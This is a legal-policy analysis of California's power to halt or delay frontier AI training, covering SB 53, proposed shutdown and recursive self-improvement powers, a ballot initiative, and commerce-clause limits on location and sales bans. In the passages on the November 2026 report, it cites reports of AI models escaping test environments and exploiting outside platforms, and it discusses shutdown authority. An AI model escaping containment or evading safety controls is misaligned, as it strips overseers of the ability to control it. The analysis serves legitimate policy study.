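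**The Full Faith and Credit Clause** requires each state to respect the "public Acts" of the others. Justice Kavanaugh suggested in his separate opinion in *Ross* that it might stop California from imposing conflicting rules on Ohio's pig farmers, since the producers said Ohio expressly allowed the methods California condemned. He quoted the legal scholar Mark Rosen, who considers this clause a more natural source for limits on a state's power outside its borders because such power is the clause's core concern.

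The difficulty is that a law permitting a practice does not require it, so an Ohio farmer can obey both states by giving his pigs more room. If one state's permission were enough to defeat another state's rule, any legislature could shield its industries by passing a law that authorised what they already did. Kavanaugh cited *Carroll v. Lanza* (1955) for the ban on "hostility" to other states' laws, but that case also gives challengers limited help. The Court there let Arkansas apply its own law to a workplace accident in Arkansas, although the worker and his employer came from Missouri.

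**The Import-Export Clause** forbids states to lay "Imposts or Duties on Imports or Exports" without the consent of Congress. Kavanaugh thought that a state might violate it by making sales depend on farming methods elsewhere. He acknowledged that since 1869 the Court has applied the clause only to foreign trade, though Scalia and Thomas had argued this was a mistake. Even if the Court applied the clause to trade between states, a challenger would have to explain why a rule about pig pens is an impost or a duty, words that ordinarily refer to taxes.

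**The Privileges and Immunities Clause** entitles citizens of each state to the privileges of citizens in the other states. Kavanaugh said that a state's attempt to regulate production in another state could raise serious questions under this clause. But the Court has long held that corporations are not citizens for this purpose, so most large businesses could not use the clause themselves. It also mainly prevents a state from treating outsiders worse than its own people, and Proposition 12 treats them alike.

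The remaining possibility is that courts could infer a limit from the equality of the states rather than from any one clause. Such a limit fits *MITE* well, because Illinois was deciding what people in other states could sell to one another. But it would be another unwritten rule for judges to enforce, which is what Scalia and Thomas disliked about the dormant commerce clause. The Ninth Circuit also declined to look for such a rule in the second fuel case.

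## What powers over frontier AI has California taken or proposed?

No California AI law in force in early December 2026 lets the state stop a frontier training run. The main statute, SB 53 of 2025, requires developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, but in November 2026 his administration proposed letting the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Legislators have begun turning those proposals into bills. The most detailed plan for delaying a developer's next training run was in a private citizen's ballot initiative, which never became law.

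### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 was the February 2024 bill with the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board among the bill's provisions. The most important duty for frontier training was to have a written safety protocol and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before starting a run. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and switching off any copies of the model that the developer controlled.

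The developer would have controlled that switch. Officials could not have ordered a halt just because a training run worried them, although the Attorney General could have asked a court to restrain a developer that broke the law. The bill covered any developer that trained a large enough model, even one with no office or computers in California.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, calling it too stringent, according to *California takes another crack at regulating AI*. He also objected that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. Nine months later, a task force he assembled concluded that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm.

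### SB 53: publish and report

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. As in SB 1047, coverage does not depend on where the chips are located.

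A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the framework must describe the company's governance and its procedures for identifying, assessing and reducing major risks. Large developers must also send risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to the National Law Review. These assessments cover the company's internal use of its models, so the state can learn about a system before customers do.

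All frontier developers, large or not, must publish transparency reports and tell the Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Under the codified text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, they must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

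The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That is at most 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue, so one fine would do little to deter it from a training run it badly wanted.

SB 53 gives the state no power to halt training. According to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis, the bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. The version analysed would have required annual third-party audits, but the final statute does not require them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

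California has one indirect route to a pause. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so if the framework promised to stop training once a model showed some dangerous ability, the state could penalise the company for continuing. But the company chooses what to promise, and it may change the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

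### Auditors and an executive order

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. He approved them early, while many other AI bills still awaited his decision (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

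Both laws help build a profession of AI inspectors, but neither lets an inspector or an official stop a training run. An auditor's alarming report would have legal effect only if another law authorized the state to act on it.

On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that began to fill that gap. High-profile cyberattacks by AI agents had recently hit governments, banks and private companies. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In it, he told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405 and asked for recommendations on new safety laws. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

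Five days later Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They were to consider placing independent assessors inside frontier AI companies and requiring those companies to build an emergency shutoff, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The order would therefore affect developers only through laws that might follow.

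### The report of 18 November

The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report by California's Government Operations Agency, which consulted the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services. Newsom released it in Washington on 18 November. It recommends legislation but has no legal force. Its proposals would take California well beyond disclosure by letting officials set standards for developers and, in some circumstances, order them to stop.

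**Standards that cover training.** The state would set baseline safety standards, whereas under SB 53 each developer largely writes its own safety rules. Developers would also have to undergo independent testing and verification during training and development as well as at release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

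How far this could delay a training run depends on whether the legislature would require developers to pass a test before continuing. That requirement would work as a licence to train, because a failed test would pause the run. A developer that only had to let testers in and publish their findings could keep training while it disputed them.

**Emergency shutdown.** Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing a dangerous model and shutting it down if necessary. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) describes the trigger as an imminent danger from an AI system that its developer "cannot or will not contain". *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) describes a narrower power, for cases where companies refuse to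 act.

The difference between these accounts could matter if a company were trying hard to contain a runaway model and failing, which would meet Saxena's description but not Johnson's. The company's cooperation would not reduce the danger, so the broader trigger makes more sense for a safety law.

Either way, the power is poorly suited to a general halt on frontier training, because it would address one dangerous system at a time, and only when the danger was imminent. It would be hard to apply to a run that might produce a hazardous model in three months, unless the partly trained model was already doing something dangerous, such as breaking out of its test environment. That case is realistic, since the governor's office said that dozens of recent incidents had involved models escaping from testing environments and exploiting weaknesses on outside platforms.

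One proposal would give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and would require developers to disclose more about how far they have automated their research. This proposal comes closest to a halt on training because it applies to how companies build new models and does not depend on an emergency.

Accounts differ on how strong the report's proposal on recursive self-improvement is. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised the report for including a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but the governor's office called the proposal a power to impose a cap. A ban would bind companies as soon as the statute took effect, whereas a power to cap would restrict nobody until an official used it, and a company could then challenge the official's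 reasons as well as the law.

The definition of recursive self-improvement would also need to be more precise. The governor's office applies the term to models designed "without human input". Read literally, that would let a developer escape the cap by having one employee approve each new design, even if AI systems had done all the research. A legislature that wanted to prevent this would have to specify how much human involvement exempts a model from the cap. A company that trained a model designed by its own staff would not be engaged in recursive self-improvement, however much computing power it used.

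Newsom's published list of proposals applies the baseline standards to "all AI companies". In Saxena's account, outside oversight applies to large developers. The list does not specify whether an order would cover a San Francisco company's computers in Texas, which is where the constitutional difficulty would begin. It also does not specify what a court would have to do before or after an emergency shutdown. A bill would need to answer both questions clearly.

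Supporters wanted quick action. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special legislative session or use his existing powers. Reich, one of the advisers, complained that a frontier developer's cafeteria received more oversight than its models.

### The race to pass a law

Newsom would be governor only until January, when Xavier Becerra, who had won the November election, would take over. On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days.

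On 1 December Newsom announced that he would issue another executive order the following week. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that the order would let state agencies start administrative work early, so they would be ready if the legislature passed new AI laws in the next few months. Nothing in Newsom's description suggested that agencies could enforce a shutdown or a cap before such laws passed. As of 5 December he had not issued the order.

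Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report, but he did not name them. Two senators had publicly proposed their own measures. McNerney wanted state safety standards and mandatory safety evaluations. Josh Becker had proposed a bill on "pacing" AI development, which Wolffe called the first of its kind.

Becker's idea may matter more for frontier training. A careful company can meet a safety standard, which governs how it trains a model, without slowing down much. A pacing law would presumably limit how fast even careful companies move. Its effect would depend on what it limited, such as computing power or the time between models, and on whether it could stop progress completely.

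Newsom preferred a special session so that the laws could take effect without the usual delay. But the new legislature was not due to be sworn in until 7 December, and Wolffe thought Becerra was more likely to make the decision. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reports and "real shutdown authority". His list omitted the cap on recursive self-improvement. A shutdown power may be easier to enact than a limit on research, though one sentence is weak evidence for this.

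In October, a California legislative committee questioned AI executives and outside experts, and lawmakers called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

### A commission that could delay the next model

Nearly a year before the November report, a Californian named Alexander Oldham drafted a much more detailed scheme. He submitted it as ballot initiative 25-0034 in December 2025 and amended it in January 2026. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) proposed a seven-member California AI Safety Commission with power to delay a company's "capability expansions".

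To be covered, a company had to have either its main location for frontier AI research in California or at least 100 people in the state working mainly on frontier AI. It also had to meet two of six tests of size, such as a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, or a training run above 10^26 operations. It also had to build or control a system above a capability threshold that the commission would set. A developer with its main research site in Austin and 99 frontier AI workers in California would not have been covered, even if millions of Californians used its models.

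"Capability expansion" included training. Until the commission wrote its own definition, the term would have covered any run that used more than 10^26 operations, or 50 per cent more than the company's previous most capable system, whichever was lower. It would also have covered enabling any recursive self-improvement. A company would have had to notify the commission 14 days in advance if the commission had certified its safety practices, and 45 days in advance if it had not.

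The commission could then have ordered an uncertified company to wait for up to 180 days. To do so, it would have had to find that the company's safety plan was materially inadequate and created a material risk of harm, that a certified competitor had shown better practices were feasible, and that a delay was necessary to stop the company from getting ahead of better-protected rivals.

The scheme's most unusual feature is its reference to competitors. Oldham wanted companies to copy the most careful developer among them, and his text expressly barred the commission from using delay orders against the whole industry. The commission could have delayed a company that lagged behind its competitors, but if every company neglected the same danger, it could not have delayed any of them for it. It therefore could not have used this power to impose a general halt.

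The commission would also have had a separate power, without that restriction, to issue emergency orders. It would have needed substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or active evasion of required safety controls. An order would have taken effect at once and expired within 14 days, unless the commission held a hearing and made written findings to extend it for up to 60 days. A company could have asked for a first court hearing within 72 hours. In principle, the commission could have sent these temporary orders to every covered developer if it had evidence about each danger.

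The penalties were far heavier than those in SB 53. A company that defied a delay or emergency order could have lost up to 20 per cent of its revenue from California during the violation. If expanding in defiance of an emergency order created a substantial risk of catastrophe, anyone who willfully and knowingly committed the offence could have gone to prison for two to six years.

Oldham also barred the commission from regulating activity "wholly outside California" unless that activity directly affected Californian users or used facilities or personnel in the state. The personnel exception would probably have covered a company whose San Francisco researchers launched a training run on chips in Texas. But another clause prevented the commission from making approval depend on changes to the training process, unless the training used Californian infrastructure or data taken unlawfully from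 Californian users. The commission could perhaps have made the company wait to train the Texas model, but could not have required it to train the model differently.

The initiative would have required companies to give 90 days' notice before moving their main research operations out of California, and it would have let the commission attach conditions to the move. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the scheme would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees and penalties on the companies. It also warned that companies might change their research and investment decisions in response.

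The Attorney General of California issued the initiative's official title and summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), on 4 February 2026. Proponents need this document before they can collect signatures. The initiative did not become law. It would have taken effect the day after voters approved it, but two weeks after the November election Newsom's office was still presenting emergency shutdown authority as a new idea.

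### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to SB 53. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) grouped both laws with Illinois's SB 315 in describing a frontier developer's plan for Congress to adopt the states' rules nationally and then preempt the states. The developer probably would not propose this if it thought those rules allowed a government to halt its training.

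## Could California ban frontier training inside the state?

California could probably ban frontier training inside its borders if the ban applied to everyone. Even Arnold & Porter, advising an industry group, said that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed within the state. The main weakness of a location ban is that the largest computing clusters are elsewhere, so most frontier training would continue unless the ban also covered researchers in San Francisco who direct machines in other states. It is less certain that this wider ban would be legal.

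### How much computing a ban would reach

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and other evidence. At the end of November 2026 it tracked 99 sites, a few of them abroad, whose computing hardware could draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. Texas had 15, Ohio and Virginia had seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa had four each. None of the five largest sites was in California.

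| Site | State | Power for computing (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,246 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 |
| Meta Prometheus | Ohio | 676 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 |

These five sites have more than a quarter of the capacity that Epoch tracks. The Abilene site closely matches the example of a San Francisco company with a cluster in Texas, because OpenAI has its head office in San Francisco. So does Anthropic, which uses the Indiana site.

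The pattern is unlikely to change soon. The five largest sites under construction or expansion are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The estimates are rough, and the ranking generally omits American sites that will draw less than about 100 megawatts when complete, so it may miss smaller clusters in California. Epoch AI also warns that one site may handle many jobs at once, so a site's capacity does not measure the size of a training run.

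California had a larger role in an older count by a mineral-rights brokerage, which Saxena (2025) reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Texas Emerged as Top State for AI Infrastructure*. California ranked second to Texas by number of sites, with eight AI data centres and about 216,000 chips. Tennessee had only four centres but more than 1.27 million chips.

Even those Californian clusters could be large enough for frontier training. If the chips were spread evenly, each site would have 27,000. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the speed assumed in the San Francisco example, one site would reach 10^26 operations in about three and a half months. A location ban would therefore stop some runs that companies could do in California today, but it would not affect the biggest clusters in the country.

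### An even-handed ban and its exemptions

A ban on every training run in California above 10^26 operations would apply equally to a Californian developer and a Texan developer renting chips in the state. It would give local companies no advantage, and those with most of their operations in California might lose the most.

That should reassure a court. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier 2026), a Cato Institute paper, argues that frontier AI needs a single national rule. But it also quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's explanation that courts often defer to state safety rules because the burden usually falls on local businesses, so the state's own politics can restrain the legislature. AI companies can lobby in Sacramento, whereas most people who bought California's raisins had no vote there.

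Exemptions could defeat this defence. If legislators let companies keep training because they were founded in California or promised to create jobs there, the state would have to prove that it had no reasonable neutral alternative. That would be hard, because a local company's training run is as dangerous as anyone else's. An exemption for models reserved for Californian users would repeat the mistake of states that tried to keep their natural gas and minnows within their borders.

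An exemption for a state-run cluster is a closer question. In *Davis*, the Supreme Court let Kentucky favour its own bonds, partly because helping a public body do public work differs from protecting private local firms. California could rely on that reasoning for a university cluster that studied AI safety. But if the cluster rented time to Californian start-ups while the ban kept private clusters idle, the exemption would look like help for local business. It would also weaken the state's claim that runs of this size are too dangerous to allow. California would be on safer legal ground if it exempted any run, public or private, that met the same safety conditions.

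Legislators would also have to be careful about what they said. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp.* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down an Iowa restriction on trucks. Justice William Brennan, concurring, found evidence in the legislative history that Iowa had wanted to shift the burdens of interstate trucking to other states. A California state senator who promised that the ban would help local firms catch up with a rival would give the challenger similar evidence.

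### What carries over from *Parker*

Frontier training in California would resemble the 1940 raisin crop in that it would take place inside the state, while most of the people who wanted the product would live elsewhere. The ban would also apply before the company had anything to ship. That timing would have been decisive under Stone's mechanical test, but a court today would also check for discrimination and apply *Pike* balancing.

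California would lack most of what helped it when Stone weighed state and national interests. The raisin program had federal backing, whereas the Justice Department now has a task force to challenge state AI laws. Congress also hasn't adopted a policy of slowing AI that a state ban could match. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of data centres until Congress had passed AI safeguards, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical one in June, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, but neither is law. A state doesn't need federal approval to regulate, but without it California could not say that Congress had already accepted the loss to people in other states.

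The raisin program also served the industry it restricted. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a program could take effect only with the consent of 65 per cent of the growers in the zone, who had to own 51 per cent of the land used for the crop. AI developers would be unlikely to consent to a ban on their own training, so California could not claim to be rescuing an important local industry, which was the interest Stone accepted. But a modern court should be less suspicious of a state that gives up income for safety than of one that raises prices for outsiders, and Stone himself named safety as a proper reason for local regulation.

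His requirement that the problem be "local in character" is harder to meet. Unlike a raisin surplus in eight California counties, an AI system that could disable power grids anywhere in the country is not a local problem.

Two years after *Parker*, Stone wrote the opinion in *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), which shows the limits of his approach. Arizona limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. Freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125 cars, Frazier writes, so railways had to split them before entering Arizona and reassemble them on the other side. Stone held that any limit on train length had to be national, although Congress had declined to set one. Frazier thinks rules about who may develop leading AI models, and how, must also be national.

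Frazier's argument is more persuasive against other kinds of AI law. A train between Texas and Los Angeles can hardly avoid Arizona, but a training run does not have to take place in California. His main practical complaint is that a developer cannot train one model to satisfy several states' conflicting requirements. But a developer can obey a location ban by training somewhere else, without breaking any other state's law.

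A challenger could still object that if every state copied California, nobody could train a frontier model in the United States. Justice O'Connor reasoned this way about a town's waste ordinance, which would have severely impaired the movement of waste if other places had adopted it. But that ordinance interfered with trade between places. If all fifty states banned an activity within their own borders, each would be deciding for its own territory, much as Iowa did when it banned distilling.

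### New York's pause on data centres

The existing law closest to a location ban restricts construction, and its justification is plainly local. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul blocked new large data centres in New York for up to a year while the state wrote rules to protect the environment and the electricity grid, Fortune (2026) reported. Her order pauses discretionary environmental permits for centres expected to draw more than 50 megawatts, whereas the legislature had passed a bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts. In early December a stricter data-centre law was still on its way to her desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

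Developers have sued over similar local pauses, though the suits WilmerHale describes mostly rely on state law. Hill County in Texas withdrew its pause after two weeks, when a developer demanded $100 million and argued that Texas counties generally cannot make zoning rules. In California, the developer of what would be the state's largest data centre is challenging Imperial County's emergency pause. The developer argues that the county needed to show a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that local opposition was not enough. WilmerHale expects dormant commerce clause challenges to follow.

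California could use the same method to keep large new clusters out. Water shortages and higher electricity bills are local harms that judges are used to weighing. But a construction pause would not stop training on existing clusters, and it would also block data centres unrelated to frontier AI.

### Weighing lost output against catastrophe

A developer that could not prove discrimination would turn to *Pike* balancing. According to Arnold & Porter, a law is most open to a *Pike* claim after *Ross* if a company cannot avoid it by leaving the state's market, cannot separate its compliant production from the rest, or cannot pass the cost on, or if consumers in other states bear much more of the cost.

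The first two descriptions do not fit a location ban well. The company can move its training to Texas and keep its other work in California. A preference for clusters near its head office sounds like one of the "methods of operation" that *Exxon* left unprotected. The developer has a better argument that the ban would hurt consumers elsewhere, because if it delayed a useful model by six months, people in the other forty-nine states would also have to wait.

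Frazier would also compare data centres and the internet to roads and railways, where the Court has been most willing to strike down neutral state laws. The comparison has some merit, but a ban on training in California would not stop data from crossing the state.

If the court went on to weigh the ban's burdens against its benefits, the developer would present evidence of relocation costs, delays and lost sales. California would need evidence of how bad a catastrophe could be and how much the ban would reduce its probability. Judges don't usually write this as a formula, but one helps show which facts matter. Let *C* be the ban's yearly cost to interstate commerce, *L* the loss to Californians in a catastrophe, and *r* the reduction in the yearly probability of that catastrophe. The expected yearly benefit is *r* × *L*. If *C* were $2 billion and *L* were $1 trillion, both invented figures,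 the benefit would equal the cost when *r* was 0.002, or one in 500. California could win with a somewhat smaller reduction, because the challenger has to prove that the burden is *clearly* excessive.

The formula counts only losses to Californians because *Pike* refers to local benefits. In *MITE*, Illinois got no credit for protecting shareholders in other states, and a court could likewise ignore lives that California saved in Ohio or France. But a catastrophe that killed people everywhere would kill Californians too, and protecting them is a local benefit even if others share it. The Ninth Circuit similarly treated California's fuel standard as a way to limit harm inside the state, even though greenhouse gases spread worldwide.

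The court would still count costs across the country but benefits only in California. About one American in nine lives there, so if a catastrophe would affect all Americans equally, the court would count only about a ninth of the benefit of preventing it. A ban worth its cost to the country as a whole might therefore look too costly under *Pike*, though probably not if the danger was very large.

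Legislators could prepare for this by describing the danger to California in particular. Oldham's ballot initiative defined catastrophic harm as "harm of exceptional severity to California". Its temporary definition included ten deaths, or damage that cut off essential services to more than 100,000 residents for over a day.

The ban should not fail just because nobody can measure the risk. In *Taylor*, the Supreme Court upheld Maine's ban on imported baitfish despite uncertainty about the risk, even though the ban discriminated against interstate commerce. A neutral law should need less proof.

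The state would still need evidence of a safety benefit. In *Raymond Motor Transportation, Inc. v. Rice* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin limit on truck length that kept out trucks pulling two trailers. As Frazier describes the case, Wisconsin offered no sound evidence that its rule made roads safer and did not rebut findings that longer trucks might be less dangerous. In *Kassel*, the Court called Iowa's safety interest "illusory".

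Those states were regulating vehicles already in wide use, so the lack of evidence counted heavily against them. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, and a state that waited for them would act too late. California could instead use expert testimony, safety tests and the recent incidents in which models escaped from their test environments. If the evidence left a judge unsure how large the risk was, the state should usually win, because the challenger has the burden of proof. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas would probably refuse to weigh the ban's benefits against its burden on interstate commerce, which would also leave the ban in place.

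### If the training simply moves

California's case would be weakest if companies had carried out the same training runs elsewhere. A model trained in Texas could endanger someone in Fresno as much as one trained next door, whereas closing a polluting factory protects its neighbours even if the owner reopens in another state. If nine-tenths of the risk in the earlier calculation moved with the training, the ban would remove only a tenth of it, and the original risk would have to be one in 50 a year for the benefit to equal the cost.

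It is hard to predict how many runs would move. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) said it was uncertain whether even Oldham's initiative would change companies' plans. Training is probably easier to move than most industries, because a company with clusters in several states can run the job in another state. If it has no spare chips there, it may have to delay or shrink the run.

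Each side would want to make arguments that undercut each other. The developer would argue that leaving California was extremely expensive, but also that the ban was useless because training would continue elsewhere. California would argue that its ban would prevent dangerous runs, even while claiming that developers could easily move to Texas. If moving is easy, the developer probably cannot show a substantial burden, and the state wins before the court weighs that burden against the ban's benefits. If moving is so hard that companies abandon the runs, the state can show a safety benefit.

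A court would be most likely to strike down the ban if companies spent heavily on moving out of California and then trained the same models elsewhere. Something similar happened in *Raymond*, where some trucking companies found it cheaper to drive around Wisconsin. This raised their shipping costs, and the state could not show that it made anyone safer. But few of the largest clusters are in California, so the total cost of moving would be modest, and a court would probably uphold a ban limited to chips in the state.

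Texas might also complain that California was shifting the danger there. Justice Brennan wrote in *Kassel*, for himself and Justice Thurgood Marshall, that Iowa could not make its own roads safer by creating more hazards on its neighbours' roads. That objection is weaker here because, if a model is equally dangerous to Californians wherever a company trains it, California gains no safety by pushing the work into Texas.

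### Researchers in San Francisco, chips in Texas

A California ban would cover the San Francisco company only if it forbade people in the state to direct training elsewhere. The company's researchers start the training job, watch for faults and change the settings while chips in Texas run the computation.

California's best argument is that it would be punishing something a person did in California. States routinely regulate acts within their borders that have consequences elsewhere. Arnold & Porter accepted that the rule against extraterritorial laws does not normally apply when a state directly regulates conduct inside its territory, even if that changes behaviour in other states. The Texas cluster could keep operating for anyone who directed it from Texas. A company with its head office in San Francisco also could not claim to have "no connection" to California, Gorsuch's phrase in the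 *Ross* footnote.

The company would reply that California really wanted to control the computation and the finished model, which are lawful and located in Texas. It would compare the ban to California's art-royalty statute, which regulated a sale in New York because the seller lived in California. Arnold & Porter also warned that having employees in a state may not let that state regulate a company's AI work elsewhere, at least if the work has little effect there. California could answer that a catastrophe would have a very large effect. But that answer would justify a ban wherever the researchers worked, so it does little to show that training in Texas is conduct in California.

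*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that state proposals on model development burden interstate commerce much more than they benefit the state and leave developers few ways to reduce that burden. It recommends that states instead regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders. Regulating use would not help if the danger arose during training, before anyone used the model.

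California has the better argument if it keeps the ban narrow. The art statute applied even if the seller did nothing in California except live there, whereas a ban on launching or supervising a run would apply only to acts in the state. The argument weakens as the banned acts become more remote from the run. A researcher in San Francisco might design a training method that a team in Austin used a year later. Punishing her for that would be close to banning research, and would also raise free-speech problems.

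Oldham's initiative shows how much the drafting matters. Its test of 100 frontier AI staff in California counted people who worked on deployment as well as research. A company could meet it with 100 people who helped Californian customers use its products, even if all its training staff were in Texas. The test may be a reasonable way to decide which companies must register with the state, but meeting it doesn't show that a company does any training there.

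His scope clause was based on the activity instead, but its exception for outside work done "using California facilities or personnel" set no minimum. One engineer in San Francisco who fixed a fault might bring an entire run under California's control, even if a team in Austin had designed and launched it. Another clause protected outside activity that had "no material connection" to California, so a court might have read the scope clause to exclude such trivial involvement.

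A safer ban would list the forbidden acts, such as starting, supervising or changing a run above the threshold while in California. It would punish the company for those acts rather than for the training in Texas. The company could avoid the ban by moving the responsible team to Nevada, or by having software on the Texas cluster start and supervise the run.

To prevent this kind of evasion, Oldham's initiative let officials disregard transactions designed mainly to let a company avoid the rules while keeping its Californian operations. That provision is easier to defend than his proposed conditions on companies that moved their main research out of the state. In *Pike*, Arizona lost because it tried to make a grower do its packing there. A condition that discouraged a company from moving its researchers would invite the same objection, even if California's reason was safety.

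The wider ban would do more to slow frontier training, because California has many of the researchers and few of the largest clusters. It would also give the developer a stronger *Pike* claim. A company can move a training job to another cluster fairly quickly, but many of its researchers may refuse to leave San Francisco, and replacing them would take a long time.

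## Could California ban the sale of models trained elsewhere?

California could probably ban the sale of frontier models to people in the state, wherever companies trained them, if the ban also covered models trained in California. The Supreme Court upheld a similar law in *Ross*. Developers would object that they cannot make a separate model for California, so the state would be choosing the model for the whole country. That objection is stronger against rules on how to train a model, because a company can obey a sales ban by blocking its model for Californians. The company could then keep training, so the ban might not halt training even if it survived in court.

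### A ban modelled on Proposition 12

Suppose California forbids anyone to sell or offer in the state a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the San Francisco company trains one in Texas. The company breaks the law only if it then sells or offers the model in California. Because the forbidden act takes place in California, the *Ross* footnote about Illinois's takeover law does little to help the company.

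The Court has accepted since the nineteenth century that a state may keep out goods it reasonably considers harmful, provided it does not purposefully discriminate. In the Ninth Circuit, California could also rely on the fuel-standard cases, which let the state consider emissions from distant plants. It could argue that a dangerous training run in Texas also threatens Californians, and that the state may refuse to let sales in California help fund that run.

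The comparison is imperfect because every extra gallon of fuel adds emissions, whereas a company trains a model once and can then sell it to any number of people. A California sales ban would reduce the risk from training only if it discouraged the company from starting the run.

California could also point to dangers from use inside the state, such as a cyberattack by a resident using the model or an AI agent malfunctioning in a hospital. The ban would reduce these dangers even if training continued elsewhere, but it would not stop someone in Texas from using the same model to attack a hospital in Fresno.

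A ban limited to models trained in other states would openly discriminate, so the law would have to cover models trained in California too, even though most of the largest clusters are elsewhere. Exempting models already on sale would also be risky. Several leading developers are based in California, and if they could keep selling their current models while a Texan newcomer could not launch a rival, the newcomer would accuse the state of protecting local firms. a16z, which invests in AI companies, warns that large in-state companies may support strict AI rules to gain this kind of protection. *Exxon* would help California, because the Supreme Court upheld Maryland's petrol-station law even though every company it displaced was from another state. California could avoid the dispute by dropping the exemption, but Californians would then lose models they already use.

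### One model for the whole country

The main objection, which Frazier makes in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, is that a frontier developer cannot make a separate product for California. A pig farmer can build new pens for the Californian market and leave the others as they are, but each training run may last several months, and a second model made to suit California would be a billion-dollar project with uncertain results. The developer will therefore train one model that satisfies California, and people in the other forty-nine states will get it, perhaps later than they otherwise would, although they had no vote on the rule.

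R Street published a longer version that Frazier wrote with Adam Thierer, so it is not independent support. They compare training to baking, where using salt instead of sugar ruins the cookies. A small change in training can permanently alter a model's behaviour, so one state's rule could affect the answers people get everywhere. A state's rules for growing a crop, by contrast, do not change how the crop grows in other states.

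The argument has some legal support. Arnold & Porter's list of good targets for a *Pike* claim included laws that prevent a company from separating its compliant production, and five justices thought that even the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden. A developer that proved California was determining what product everyone gets would have stronger facts than the pork producers did.

Frazier is right about some laws. If California required developers to remove certain biology papers from their training data and another state required them to keep those papers in, no single model could satisfy both laws. But a sales ban does not require a developer to change its training. The company can train one model, sell it without delay in the other forty-nine states and abroad, and withhold it from California.

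The company would need another training run only to make a new model it could lawfully sell to Californians, and that run would be smaller. For example, if the frontier model took 10^27 operations, a model just below the threshold would take less than a tenth of the computing. The company could also keep offering Californians its older, smaller models.

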